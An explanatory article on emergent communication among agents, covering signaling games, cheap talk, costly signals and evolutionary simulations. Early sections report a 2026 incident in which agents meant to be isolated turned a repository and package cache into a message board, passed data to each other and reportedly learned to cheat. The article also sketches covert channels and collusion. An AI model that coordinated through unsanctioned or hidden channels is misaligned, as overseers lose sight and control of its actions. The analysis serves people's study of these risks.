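# When AI agents develop communication nobody trained them for

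## What counts as communication that nobody trained for

Emergent communication is communication that develops among agents who start without a shared code. The agents may be animals, simulated robots, programs learning to play a game, or language models working with software tools. The philosopher David Lewis gave the subject one of its first formal treatments in his 1969 book *Convention*, which analyzes how a mark with no meaning of its own can come to stand for something. Biologists have since built similar models of alarm calls and courtship displays, and computer scientists have set up games to see whether artificial agents start to communicate.

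AI agents sometimes signal to one another although no one rewarded them for it, but they also sometimes ignore a channel that their designers built for them. The subject became a practical concern in 2026, when the AI company OpenAI disclosed that agents it meant to keep apart had turned a software repository into a shared message board (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Whether a case like that is communication "nobody trained for" depends on what one means by "communication" and "training", and people use both words loosely.

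### Signals and cues

Cartmill uses two examples from birds to distinguish signals from cues. A signal is an act or mark that affects a receiver's behavior and that the sender produces because of that effect. Birds of some species, for example, act as though they had a broken wing, which draws predators away from the nest. A cue is a trace or behavior that informs others, although the sender did not produce it for that purpose. When a pigeon limps because of an injured leg, a predator can take the limp as evidence of poor health and change its behavior in response.

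Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, distinguishes signals from cues and coercion by what evolved for the interaction. With a signal, the sender's behavior evolved to affect the receiver, and the receiver's response evolved to be affected by it. With a cue, only the receiver's response evolved for that purpose. For example, wolves may well have evolved to notice a limp, but deer did not evolve to limp in order to inform wolves. With coercion, only the sender's behavior did, as in a shove, which moves the other animal whether or not it has a response ready. Communication in this sense requires both a sender who signals and a receiver whose response fits the signal.

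The biologists' definition can also cover learned signals, although the word "evolve" suits animals better than software. According to the OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, selection need not work on genes, since individual learning and social transmission also keep some behaviors and discard others. For an AI agent, the "because" in the definition can then mean either that training strengthened a behavior for its effect on a receiver, or that the agent produced the behavior after reasoning about that effect.

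OpenAI's repository contained both a cue and a signal. Agents in separate sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) fetched software packages from the same service, and its cache showed what others had fetched. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents could notice this activity before anyone had started to communicate on purpose. Those traces were cues. Some weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, another agent had left a file there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" This note was a signal because the agent wrote it after working out that it could reach other agents that way. Whether training had also strengthened such behavior is a separate question.

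### The smallest signaling game

In a signaling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal then acts. In the smallest case, food is in the left or right box with equal probability. The sender sees where it is and raises a red or blue flag. The receiver sees the flag and opens one box. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues give both players in this kind of game a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not. The players therefore have full common interest, meaning they prefer the same outcomes. The flags are also cheap talk, because raising one doesn't itself affect the payoffs or commit either player to anything.

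Each player has four strategies, which makes 16 pairs. A pair's average payoff is the mean of its payoffs when the food is on the left and when it is on the right.

| Sender | Receiver: red → left, blue → right | Receiver: red → right, blue → left | Receiver: always left | Receiver: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left → red, right → blue | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Left → blue, right → red | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
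| Always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the 16 pairs always succeed and two always fail. In the remaining 12, either the choice of flag does not depend on where the food is or the choice of box does not depend on the flag, so the receiver opens the right box half of the time by luck.

The two perfect pairs are called signaling systems. Nothing in the game favors one over the other, so red can mean either left or right. Whichever meaning takes hold is a convention, a practice that each participant keeps following because the others do. In the four pairs at the bottom right, called babbling, the flags carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

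Suppose the players are babbling, with the sender always raising the red flag and the receiver always opening the left box. If only the sender changes and begins to match flags to food, the payoff stays at ½ because the receiver still opens the left box. It also stays at ½ if only the receiver begins to respond to the flag, since the flag is always red. If both change at once without agreeing on a code, they are as likely to choose a pair of rules that always fails as one that always succeeds, so the average payoff is still ½. Communication would double their payoff, but neither player gains by starting alone. Starting alone loses nothing when the food is equally likely to be in either box, but unequal odds or a penalty for using flags can make it worse than babbling.

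The table includes the "always" strategies because leaving them out, as Skyrms argues in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, makes the problem too easy. The players would then know from the outset that states and signals matter, and learning this is much of the difficulty.

Cues offer a way around the deadlock. If the sender already behaves differently in the two states for reasons of its own, the receiver can raise its payoff from ½ to 1 just by paying attention. Once the receiver responds, the sender can gain by keeping or exaggerating the behavior. Smit gives the example of a dog that bares its teeth in order to bite. Others learn to flee at the sight, and baring the teeth becomes a threat in its own right. He thinks signals are unlikely to arise without such a first stage, since sender and receiver would need to make complementary changes at the same moment. Blythe and Scott-Phillips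 (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, reach a similar conclusion from simulated evolution, but add that communication can start from a pre-existing reaction as well as a pre-existing action.

OpenAI describes the same sequence in its agents. An agent would leave a note in an external system, usually as its own memory aid. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone, and saw that they could collaborate there.

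### Signaling without listening

The table also shows why one should measure the two halves of communication separately. A sender in the top row who faces a receiver that always opens the left box sends perfectly informative flags to no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call the sender's half positive signaling: an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or on what it does. The receiver's half is positive listening. In symbols, an agent with policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and observation *o* listens if there is some message *m* from another agent for which

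‖π(*o*, *m*) − π(*o*, **0**)‖ > 0,

where **0** stands for an empty message and the bars measure how far apart the two resulting courses of behavior are. Put less formally, some message would make it act differently from the way it acts on silence.

Lowe and colleagues concede that these definitions are very loose and that most agents able to communicate will meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how fully agents meet them than whether they do. They also found trained agents that signaled without listening, which an observer who looked only at the messages would have mistaken for talking. Positive signaling also doesn't establish that a message is a signal in the biologists' sense. Messages can line up with actions merely because the same network produces both, which makes them closer to a limp than to a broken-wing display.

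### Four ways for agents to change

Much of the argument over "untrained" communication is about which process produced it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behavior) so that rewarded actions become more likely. In a common picture of this process, which *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses for the two-state game, the receiver has one urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for the signal it received, performs the act, and adds another ball of that kind to the urn if the act was rewarded.

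Evolutionary selection changes a population without changing the individuals in it. Strategies that earn more than average become more common. In the standard model, the replicator dynamics, the share *x*ᵢ of strategy *i* changes at the rate *x*ᵢ × (payoff of *i* − average payoff). Mutation supplies new variants.

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in several steps with tools, memory or other agents. Unlike the players of the flag game, who start with no words, the model has already learned human language from text before it begins its task, and it has often been trained further with reinforcement learning.

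In-context learning happens when a model changes its behavior because of what it reads during use, while its parameters stay the same. A model that finds a list of abbreviations in a shared file can start using them at once. The change ends when the text is no longer in the model's context, unless the agent or its peers have saved the text somewhere they will read again.

### What "untrained" can mean

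In the weakest sense, communication is untrained when the designers supply a channel but don't reward the messages themselves. The agents of Lowe and colleagues could send each other symbols without penalty, and were rewarded only for the actions they then took. But a reward for the task may still train the messages. In a referential game, a speaker describes an item that a listener must pick out. Describing is all the speaker can do, so every reward for success is a reward for describing well. "Nobody trained for it" then means little more than that nobody chose the code. Blythe and Scott-Phillips make a stronger criticism of most earlier models of how communication evolves. They argue that because the modeler fixes the channel, the roles or the possible signals in advance, such models can show how a communication system changes but not how one begins.

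In a second sense, agents have no supplied channel and must improvise one from something meant for another use. OpenAI's repository is one example. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) give a subtler one in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*. They trained simulated pursuers to catch a faster evader. Each pursuer saw where its teammates were and received nothing else from them. With their proposed training method, one pursuer's position carried up to 0.375 bits of information per time step about what a teammate did next, compared with at most 0.15 bits for the other methods they tested. They call these positions implicit signals. Some may be cues under the stricter definition, because a pursuer has to stand somewhere to catch anything, and a measure of influence doesn't show whether the pursuer chose its position partly for the effect on a teammate.

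Meanings can also form during use, while the parameters stay fixed. METR reports that the agents on OpenAI's message board developed norms around words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP during an evaluation. The model had learned the English meaning of "hold" in training, but the agents developed a new use for the word: one agent could post it to make others, working on different tasks, wait for that agent.

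People can reasonably disagree about a fourth case, in which training rewarded the behavior by accident. OpenAI's review found that, in rare instances during training, agents without the company's collaboration tool learned to use improvised channels, and that training then reinforced the habit. Huckins (2026), in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the models had been "inadvertently trained to cheat and to communicate with each other". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more cautiously that training may have reinforced some of the behaviors behind the incident.

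This communication was untrained in the sense that the developers did not intend it, but the reward's effect on the parameters at least partly trained it. Reward strengthens only what an agent has already done, so something else must explain the first note. OpenAI believes that the behavior generalized from training with the official tool, where working with other agents is rewarded. Its figures only partly fit a simple account of reinforcement. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. METR did not set out to check OpenAI's claims about training, so those claims rest on the company's own analysis.

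### Three risks that come apart

Unsanctioned coordination is joint action that the agents' operators did not permit, whether the agents hide it or not. For example, two agents told to work separately might share a file they both need. A covert channel carries messages that an overseer does not recognize as messages. An agent that writes weekly summaries could order the items to tell a second agent which supplier to pick, and a reviewer would see only a list. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participating agents at a third party's expense. Two sellers' pricing programs, for instance, might each keep prices high because the other does, so buyers pay more.

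These are easy to confuse. The file swap breaks a rule but need not be secret or harm anyone. OpenAI's agents wrote their May 2026 notes in plain English, and an internal team observed message-board activity that month, so the channel was unsanctioned but not covert. Still, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize it existed. A covert channel can also serve work that the operator allows. For example, two agents with permission to plan together might drift into a shorthand that a monitor mistakes for noise. The pricing programs can collude without a channel, and their owners may have wanted this result, in which case the collusion is sanctioned.

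Not all writers use these terms in the same way. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents left on the public internet. It uses "collude" for any cooperation that gives agents an advantage on their task in a way their developers did not intend. Under the narrower definitions, that is unsanctioned coordination. It is also collusion if it harms someone else, such as a customer who relies on test scores that the agents inflated by sharing answers.

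## When signaling theory says a signal pays

In the game with two boxes and two flags, a shared code doubles what the players earn, but a player gains nothing by stopping babbling if the other continues. Signaling theory therefore has to explain both when a code is worth having and how players who start without one could develop it.

Lewis's *Convention* helps explain why players keep to a code they already have. Each of the two signaling systems is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who changes strategy alone loses. Babbling is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing alone, but with equal odds it is not strict. Lewis leaves open whether players who do not reason about each other can get from babbling to a code, a question Skyrms took up in his 2010 book *Signals*.

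### Learning a code by trial and error

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, answered yes for the smallest game. In their version of the urn model, the sender also learns, using one urn for each state. Each of the sender's urns starts with one red and one blue ball, and each of the receiver's starts with one "left" and one "right" ball. Both players add a ball after a success.

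Suppose that in the first round the food is on the left, the sender raises red, and the receiver opens the left box. The sender now raises red for "left" two times in three, and the receiver opens the left box on seeing red two times in three. Their chance of success in the next round rises only from 50% to about 51.4%, but the win also affects what they learn when the food is on the right. In that case the sender still raises either flag equally often, but red now succeeds one time in three and blue one time in two. Blue therefore gains new balls faster, which moves the pair toward a code where red means "left" and blue means "right".

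Argiento and colleagues proved that such tilts grow into a working code. With equally likely states, the share of successful rounds approaches 100% with probability 1, and each of the two codes emerges half the time. Babbling is an unstable resting point of the process. The theorem describes what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, so it doesn't show how many rounds reliable communication would take.

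It also depends on the equal odds. If the food is usually on the left, a receiver that always opens the left box already does well, and its urns can fill with "left" balls before the flags mean anything. Argiento and colleagues report simulations in which learning seems to end there, with the receiver ignoring the flag. Huttegger and colleagues describe the same problem in evolving populations, and random mutation partly solves it. The outcome depends on how often receivers mutate compared with senders. At equal rates, almost every population reaches a signaling system. If receivers mutate rarely enough relative to senders, a population can settle with nearly all receivers choosing the act that suits the more likely state. A plausible reason is that an informative sender gains nothing extra until some receivers respond to its signals.

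Games with three or more states contain another trap, even when the states are equally likely. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. The receiver answers signals 2 and 3 with act 3, and on signal 1 it guesses between acts 1 and 2. The pair always succeeds in state 3 and succeeds half the time in the other two states, for an overall success rate of two thirds. They could do better by using signal 3 for state 2, but both would have to change together. If only the sender changes, the receiver still answers signal 3 with act 3, which fails in state 2. If only the receiver changes, it answers signal 3 with act 2, which fails because the sender still uses that signal only for state 3.

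Argiento and colleagues saw simulations end this way but left open whether the learners were just slow, as they suspected might be the case. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) settled the question for any number of states and signals in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*. They call a signal that covers several states a bottleneck, and a state with several signals a synonym. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but not necessarily to the maximum. Learning can end, with positive probability, in any arrangement that uses every state and signal, as long as no link between a state and a signal belongs to both a synonym and a bottleneck. One arrangement they draw reaches 80% of the best possible efficiency. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such endings are. It does show that the certainty of the two-state game is a special case, and that a half-informative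 code can be a permanent result of learning, not just an early stage.

### What a signal is worth

Even a perfect code is worth only as much as it adds to what the receiver could do without it. Suppose that the common state has probability *p*, that the right act earns 1 and any other act 0, and that the pair pays *c* for a message in every round. A receiver acting blind always picks the act for the common state and earns *p* on average. With a perfect code the pair earns 1 − *c*. The gain from signaling is therefore

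1 − *p* − *c*.

In the flag game this comes to ½. If *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.15, it comes to 1 − 0.9 − 0.15 = −0.05. The pair then earns 0.85 with a flawless code and 0.90 with no code. Agents trained on that payoff should learn to stop signaling, so an idle channel would not show that they were incapable of using it.

The pair loses because the sender sends a message every round. If the sender speaks only in the rare state, as with alarm calls, and the receiver takes silence to mean the common one, the average message cost drops to (1 − *p*)*c*. The gain becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), or +0.085 with the same numbers. Sending a message every round can still be worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If the penalty for missing the rare state is 5 instead of 1, acting without a message loses 0.5 on average, so sending one every round at 0.15 each leaves the pair 0.35 better off.

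The main loss from sending a message is often the work the sender could have done instead. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) model a speaker that earns *u* for the team whenever it does something other than signal, and a listener that guesses among *n* equally likely options. Communication is then the best policy only if *u* + 1/*n* < 1. This is the same condition, with 1/*n* as the chance that a blind guess is right and *u* as what the team loses when the speaker signals.

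A message is also useless, however easy it is to send, if it would not improve what the receiver does. This happens when the receiver already knows what the message would tell it. In *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, Blythe and Fisch (2025) simulated agents for whom the topic was always clear before anyone signaled. The agents still settled on signaling habits, but some signals fell out of use and the resulting code conveyed less, because no agent depended on it. A message is also useless when the receiver cannot act on the information, or when the same act is best whatever the information is. This is easy to overlook because the two sides may have exactly the same interests. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) generated three-state games at random, and in about one in nine of those with complete common interest, the same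 act was best in every state.

When interests are totally opposed, so that whatever helps the receiver hurts the sender by as much, the sender does best to reveal nothing the receiver can use, and no equilibrium involves signaling. But Huttegger and colleagues describe evolving populations with such interests that never reach equilibrium. Senders fall into habits, receivers exploit them, and senders change. For stretches of this process, the signals carry information.

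### When interests partly agree

Most senders and receivers have interests that are partly shared and partly opposed. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives a small example. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

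In state 3 the sender and receiver both want act 2, so the sender benefits from signaling that state clearly. In states 1 and 2 the sender wants act 3, while the receiver would prefer a different act in each, so the sender uses one signal for both. A receiver that cannot tell the two states apart gets 8 from act 3 and only 5 on average from guessing, so it chooses act 3 and the sender gets 10. The sender would get only 2 if it used a separate signal for each state, so it benefits from being vague, though it never sends a false signal.

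Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that this kind of vagueness is a general feature of cheap talk between players whose interests differ by degree. In the version MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, an adviser knows the state of the economy, *t*, and a decision maker does not. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker chooses an act *y* and loses (*y* − *t*)². The adviser loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so it always wants an act that is higher by *b*, its bias, than the decision maker does. Both know the size of the bias.

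Completely honest reporting cannot last here. If the receiver believed every report, a sender that saw *t* would report *t* + *b* to get the act it wanted. The receiver would then have no reason to keep believing the reports.

Suppose instead that the sender says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the state is below or above some threshold *t*₁. The receiver's best reply is the middle of the range it has just heard about, which is *t*₁/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*₁)/2 for "high". The sender will keep to the threshold only if it is indifferent between the two replies when the state is exactly *t*₁. Its ideal act must then lie halfway between them:

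*t*₁ + *b* = ½[*t*₁/2 + (1 + *t*₁)/2], which gives *t*₁ = ½ − 2*b*.

At a bias of 0.1 the threshold is 0.3, and the receiver replies to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A sender in state 0.3 wants a reply of 0.4, equally far from both. It prefers 0.15 in any lower state and 0.65 in any higher state, so it has no reason to lie. "High" covers more than twice as wide a range as "low" because the receiver has to discount a message that the sender is tempted to overuse.

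By the same reasoning, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three ranges therefore need at least 4*b* + 8*b* = 12*b*, so they fit between 0 and 1 only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.1, at most two messages can survive. At 0.25, the threshold reaches 0, "low" disappears, and only babbling is left.

At a bias of 0.1, even two vague words cut the receiver's average loss from 0.083 under babbling to 0.031, and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041. But nothing guarantees that the players will use them. The general theorem, as given in lecture slides from Columbia University, is that every number of messages from one up to the maximum has its own equilibrium, so babbling remains possible however close the players' interests are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the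 original proof, but the theorem still holds.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the players always disagree in the same direction and by the same amount. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez studied games without that regularity. They generated games with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, and drew every payoff at random from 0 to 99. They measured common interest by checking whether sender and receiver ranked each pair of acts the same way in each state. The score runs from 0, when they disagree on all nine comparisons, to 1, when they agree on all nine. They sampled 1,500 games at each level of common interest and searched for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state.

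The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. At low levels only a small minority had one, but some did even when sender and receiver ranked the acts in exactly opposite order in every state. In one constructed example with no common interest by this measure, the sender conveyed 0.67 of the 1.58 bits of information needed to identify one of three states.

This is possible because agents that rank the acts in opposite orders can still have an acceptable compromise. In one state of that example, each side's favorite act gives it 6 and the other 0, but a third act gives both of them 5. The receiver would like to switch to its favorite, but it doesn't because the sender sometimes sends the same signal in another state, where that act would give the receiver nothing. The ambiguity protects the compromise, though not very securely, since the receiver could start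 to ignore the signals without lowering its payoff. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that information can flow at equilibrium when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Their result does undermine the assumption that two agents cannot communicate if their interests conflict over every decision.

They also point out that evolution may never reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. Conversely, populations can communicate even when no equilibrium conveys any information. Huttegger and colleagues discuss such a game, in which signals are free, the sender always wants the same act, and the receiver wants to match its act to the state. When successful strategies spread by imitation, with rare mutations, a small population spends 57% of its time signaling perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. Going from babbling to honest signals raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to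 0.88 and the receiver's from 0.6 to 1. Cheating would then bring the sender only 0.12 more, so populations leave babbling more readily than they leave honesty. The effect fades as the population grows.

### How a cost can keep senders honest

A penalty for signaling can discourage a sender from signaling at all, but it can also give the receiver reason to believe the signals that are sent. Bhuckory and Krishnamachari (2024), in *The Signaler-Responder Game*, simulated a signaler that sometimes needs help and a responder that can make a trip to provide it. Both earn 1 when help meets a need, and each trip reduces the responder's payoff by 0.8. When signaling carried no penalty and a need arose one time in ten, the signaler split its choices evenly between always calling and calling only when in need, and the responder learned not to make the trip. A false call gains the signaler nothing in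 this game, so any penalty for signaling, however small, would make it a loss.

A small sacrifice is enough there because a false call brings the signaler no benefit. More is needed when the signaler would gain by lying. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) traces the standard account to Spence's model of education and Zahavi's model of animal signals. Suppose an employer pays 1 more to a worker it believes to be able, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.5 for an able worker and 1.2 for a less able one. Able workers gain 0.5 overall by getting the degree, while less able workers would lose 0.2. The employer can then identify able workers by their degrees, even if the degree teaches nothing. If the effort were equivalent to losing 0.5 for everyone, all workers would get the degree and the employer couldn't use it to distinguish them.

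For a signal to be reliable, it has to cost liars more, relative to what they gain, than it costs honest senders. Economists formalize this as the single-crossing condition, which says that whenever a lower type would accept a costlier signal in exchange for better treatment, a higher type strictly prefers to. The difference can also be in the benefit. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a child wants food whether or not it is in need, but a parent wants to feed it only if it is. A needy child gains more from the food, so a cry with the right cost is worth making only if the child is in need.

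Honest signaling of this kind is wasteful. The able worker spends 0.5 to prove an ability that a fully informed employer would have rewarded without proof. In Sobel's standard model, every type of sender except the lowest is worse off than if the receiver had known the truth.

A lower cost can still produce partial honesty. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 to a worker, and the degree costs able workers 0.2 and less able workers 0.6. If employers trusted every degree, everyone would get one. But if employers trust a degree only 60% of the time, a less able worker expects to gain exactly what the degree costs, so only some get one, while an able worker still comes out 0.4 ahead. When just enough less able workers get degrees that employers do equally well whether or not they trust one, neither side has a reason to change. According to Huttegger and colleagues, evolving populations reach these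 hybrid outcomes from a large share of starting points, and fully honest signaling from surprisingly few. Hybrids would also make sense of a persistent finding in experiments and field studies that real signals generally cost too little to guarantee honesty by themselves. In the job-market model, an outcome in which nobody gets a degree and employers ignore degrees is stable no matter what a degree costs.

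### How a first signal starts

Signaling costs make it harder for communication to start. Cope and McBurney consider a team that already does as well as it can without communicating, and a simple optimizer that keeps the best-scoring variant. A new code survives only if the listener's accuracy on receiving a signal exceeds *u* + 1/*n*, the same sum as before. With five options and *u* = 0.3, accuracy has to jump from the 20% of a blind guess to more than 50% in one step. Selection would discard a mutation that raised accuracy to 40%, even though the agents would then be communicating.

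Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues (2012), in *How do communication systems emerge?*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem and discuss two solutions from the literature on animals. Ritualization turns a cue into a signal, as with the dog's bared teeth. As Bhuckory and Krishnamachari restate the conditions, the act must benefit the actor even if nobody reacts, and some reaction to it must benefit the reactor. In sensory manipulation, a sender learns to trigger a reaction that the receiver already has for other reasons. For example, an animal might attract a hungry potential mate by moving like prey. Here the reaction has to benefit both sides. Communication can also emerge if a sender can make its intention to communicate known, though humans may be the only ones who can do this.

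Biologists seem to find more cases of ritualization, and the later simulations of Blythe and Scott-Phillips suggest a reason. Communication that began from an existing reaction was more likely to collapse because its signals were less reliable. In the simulations of *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, signals that grew out of a cue, the timing of nest visits, also evolved faster than signals based on amplitude, which required sender and receiver to change together.

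Cope and McBurney's own proposal is a form of sensory manipulation in which the listener learns its response from the environment. If food gives off a sound, a listener benefits from learning to follow it, and a partner can then call the listener over by making the same sound. They tested this with two agents on a grid who had to reach a resource together to collect it. With reinforcement learning, agents whose signals partly overlapped with the resource's earned an average reward of 11.9, against 9.8 with no overlap. Results without overlap also varied far more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 7.9 against 1.3. With full overlap, the agents improved earliest but finished lowest, at 8.5, probably because a listener could no longer tell a partner from a resource. With partial overlap, the agents imitated the resource more as their rewards climbed and less once the rewards leveled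 off. In a separate test with simulated evolution, seven of ten runs failed whether or not imitation was possible, so that test provides only weak evidence.

An agent can also get past the deadlock by working out what its partner wants. In *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues penalized agents for both sending and listening. Signals mean nothing at first, so the agents only lose by using them. Both cut back, and often they give up before a code can form. The higher the penalty, the fewer pairs succeeded. When agents could see each other's rewards and use them to predict each other's choices, they could succeed even when the penalty was high.

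The exception was pairs in which both agents planned on the assumption that the other would adapt to them. Only about half of these pairs succeeded, as would be expected if each agent picks one of the two possible codes and waits for its partner to follow. The word "necessary" in the title is also too strong, because agents without a model of their partner did learn when costs were low, and Lőrincz and colleagues themselves note that a partner who does not change can serve as a teacher.

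In all of these learning models, a reward tells the agents whether they understood each other. Blythe and Fisch object that this feedback is itself a form of communication, so it cannot explain where communication comes from. Their agents receive none. Each one remembers which signals others seemed to use for which meanings, and uses them in proportion. On hearing a signal, it guesses the meaning from the context and its own habits, and stores the guess as if it were right. Suppose that one signal is by chance slightly more common than the rest for some meaning. The pull toward it is strongest on the agents who use it least, so its overall share grows. In a large and well-connected population a code emerges if

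λα < *C*(1 − *V*)(*A* − (1 − *V*)/(1 + *V*)).

Here λ is the rate of forgetting and α is the strength of a built-in tendency to use any signal for anything. *C* is how far the context narrows down the topic, *A* is how well speaker and listener agree on the likely topic beforehand, and *V* is how much agents differ in their habits. Each of these three has a maximum of 1. If the agents are identical, *V* is 0, so the right-hand side cannot be positive and no code forms. At *V* = 0.5, *A* has to be somewhat above one third for a code to form.

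This condition does not depend on the number of meanings. With feedback the number matters, because early guesses among many meanings nearly always fail and so earn no reinforcement. A code then starts from nothing only if there are fewer than 1/(λα) meanings, which is 2,000 for λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05. The model arguably moves the difficulty elsewhere, since agents who already tend to have the same topic in mind have solved part of the problem. Blythe and Fisch accept this. They attribute the alignment to a general capacity for shared intentions, and conclude that species with little of this capacity could not have built a large learned code.

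### What the models give the players

The players in these models need very little intelligence, but the models' assumptions make communication easier. Hu and colleagues' learners may not know they have a partner, but they have fixed roles, signals with no other use, perfect memory and identical payoffs. Crawford and Sobel's players know the exact size of the bias and reason without error. Payoffs also stay fixed over time, except in some of Bhuckory and Krishnamachari's simulations, where agents adapted faster if they discarded their old beliefs whenever the costs changed.

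These models give agents a channel from the start, so they can't predict whether agents will notice that something meant for another purpose, such as a file or a cache, could carry messages. The proofs also don't show how long a code would take to develop. An equilibrium result shows that a code would last if agents had it, and a limit theorem shows that they would reach it eventually, which might be long after any actual training run has ended.

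Language-model agents already share English, so they mostly avoid the main obstacle in the urn models, which is settling what each flag means. The conditions on value and common interest still apply. The audience half of the deadlock also remains, because even a perfectly clear note benefits its writer only if another agent opens the file.

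## Signals that evolved in simulated creatures and robots

Rewarding success in a signaling game is close to rewarding communication itself. Simulated evolution can test whether signals emerge when the reward is less directly tied to communication. A programmer puts a population of agents into an artificial world and gives each one a genome, a string of numbers that fixes its behavior for life. Agents that do well pass on their genomes with small random changes. In the experiments below, agents did well by eating, surviving or moving about together. They earned nothing for signaling itself, so signals could spread only if they helped agents do one of these things.

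### When calls spread in a grid world

Reggia, Schulz and colleagues (2001), in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*, built a world of 60 by 60 cells with scattered food, roaming predators and typically 200 agents. Built-in rules made the agents flee any predator they saw and walk to any food they saw. They could see only three cells ahead, but a call carried six cells in every direction, so it could alert an agent to food or a predator it would have missed. But a hunting predator that heard a call turned toward the caller, and a food call brought rivals to the same meal.

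Each agent was one of four types: silent, calling on reaching food, calling on seeing a predator, or calling in both cases. Two bits in the genome set the type. Every run started with only silent agents, and each bit had a 0.3% chance of flipping in a newborn. Over time, mutation alone would spread each kind of call to half the population, as happened in control worlds without food or predators, where calling made no difference. Therefore, only a share well above or below half suggests that calling helps or hurts.

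In a world with 20 predators and eight rich food sites, about 90% of the agents ended up calling about both. But when the world held 50 agents or fewer, calling did not rise above the control level, because callers rarely had another caller within earshot. With 100 or more, silent agents almost disappeared.

Alarm calls spread easily when breeding depended only on survival. To replace agents that had died, the simulation drew some candidates from the living and bred the two with the most stored food. If it drew only two, both became parents however little food they had, but stored food mattered a great deal if it drew ten. In runs without food calls, alarm callers made up 95% of the population with two candidates, 22% with three and 4% with ten.

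Reggia and colleagues attribute this to the time alarm callers spent fleeing. In the two-candidate runs, a third of them were fleeing at any given moment, compared with 14% of silent agents, so predators killed fewer of them, but more starved. The predators and the calls were the same in every version. A designer who bred these agents for eating well, assuming this would also select for survival, would have bred out the alarm calls.

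The success of food calls depended most on how the food was distributed. Reggia and colleagues divided 1,600 units of food among different numbers of sites, with no predators present. With between about 4 and 16 sites, food callers took over the population. With 40 or more, calling became a handicap, because each site held little food and another was never far away, so a silent agent could find one without help and keep the food to itself. With a single huge site, calling neither helped nor hurt. Food calls did best when there were a few sites that were hard to find and held more than an agent could eat. With eight sites of at least 100 units each, nearly every agent became a food caller under every selection rule they tried.

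Results were less stable when the sites held little food. With eight sites of ten units each, food callers made up only 32% of the population when the simulation paired parents at random and scattered the young. The share rose to 89% when agents bred with their nearest neighbors and the young started life near their parents. Callers gather at food, so a caller's nearest neighbor is more likely to be another caller. Wagner, Reggia and colleagues reviewed such simulations in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* and also concluded that spatial constraints encourage signaling, although they can leave different areas with different dialects.

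It is less clear why local breeding helps. Neighbors may be relatives, so a caller's genes benefit when others eat, or callers may simply do better when more callers are close enough to hear. Reggia and colleagues did not separate the two explanations, but suggested doing so by placing the young near agents other than their parents. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) describes how earlier models in which offspring stayed near their parents had already led to the same dispute.

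A more basic limit of the study is that the same bit made an agent both call about food and respond to food calls, and the same was true for predators. A mutant therefore gained the call and the response together, with the meaning already fixed. This avoids the deadlock in which neither sender nor receiver gains by starting alone. It also rules out freeloaders that listen but stay silent, which Reggia and colleagues acknowledge should have the advantage when unrelated agents compete for food. Their results indicate when a working code is worth having, but not how calls and responses come to match or whether the code would survive cheating.

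### Robots that shared food or hid it

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues let signaling and responding to signals evolve separately. Ten simulated robots foraged in an arena three meters square that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper under each one. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost points at the same rate at the poison. It could also switch on a ring of blue light that other robots could see.

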